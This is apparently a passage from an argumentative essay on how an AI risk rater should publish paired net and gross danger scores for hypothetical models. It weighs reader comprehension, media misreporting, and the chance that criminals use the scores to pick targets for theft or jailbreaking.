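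The committee's warning is an expert prediction about readers rather than a test of them, and README's report is about security staff, who are not typical readers. An AI rater could get better evidence cheaply by showing the results for Models A, B and C to several groups in different formats, then asking which model they would offer to the public and which they would guard most closely against theft. People who saw only the net scores would have no way to answer the theft question. If people who saw both figures did no better, that format would need more work.

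Another objection is that journalists will merge the two figures or drop one, and some surely will. A headline that gave only Model B's 80 would make it sound over three times as dangerous to use as Model A, and one that gave only the 20 would make the two sound equally safe in every way. A rater can't control this, but it can make it less easy by publishing the pair as a single phrase, including both figures in every chart and data file, and not offering a ranking of net scores alone. FIRST's labels are a similar idea, but README describes habits from before the labels were introduced, so it doesn't show whether they work.

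The hardest objection is that criminals might use a high gross score to choose which model to steal or jailbreak, and a developer might even boast about the score. The added danger from a broad score is probably small, because developers already promote their models' abilities, and a broad level like Astra's reveals little detail. A current list of the topics on which a model's safeguards are weakest would be much more useful to a criminal.

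The rater can publish capability in broad levels and leak rates in coarse bands, and give the details to the developer and regulators. It can also wait to disclose a particular weakness until the developer has had time to fix it. Attackers would still learn something, but without the gross figure, the people who have to defend against a stolen or jailbroken model would not know what to prepare for.
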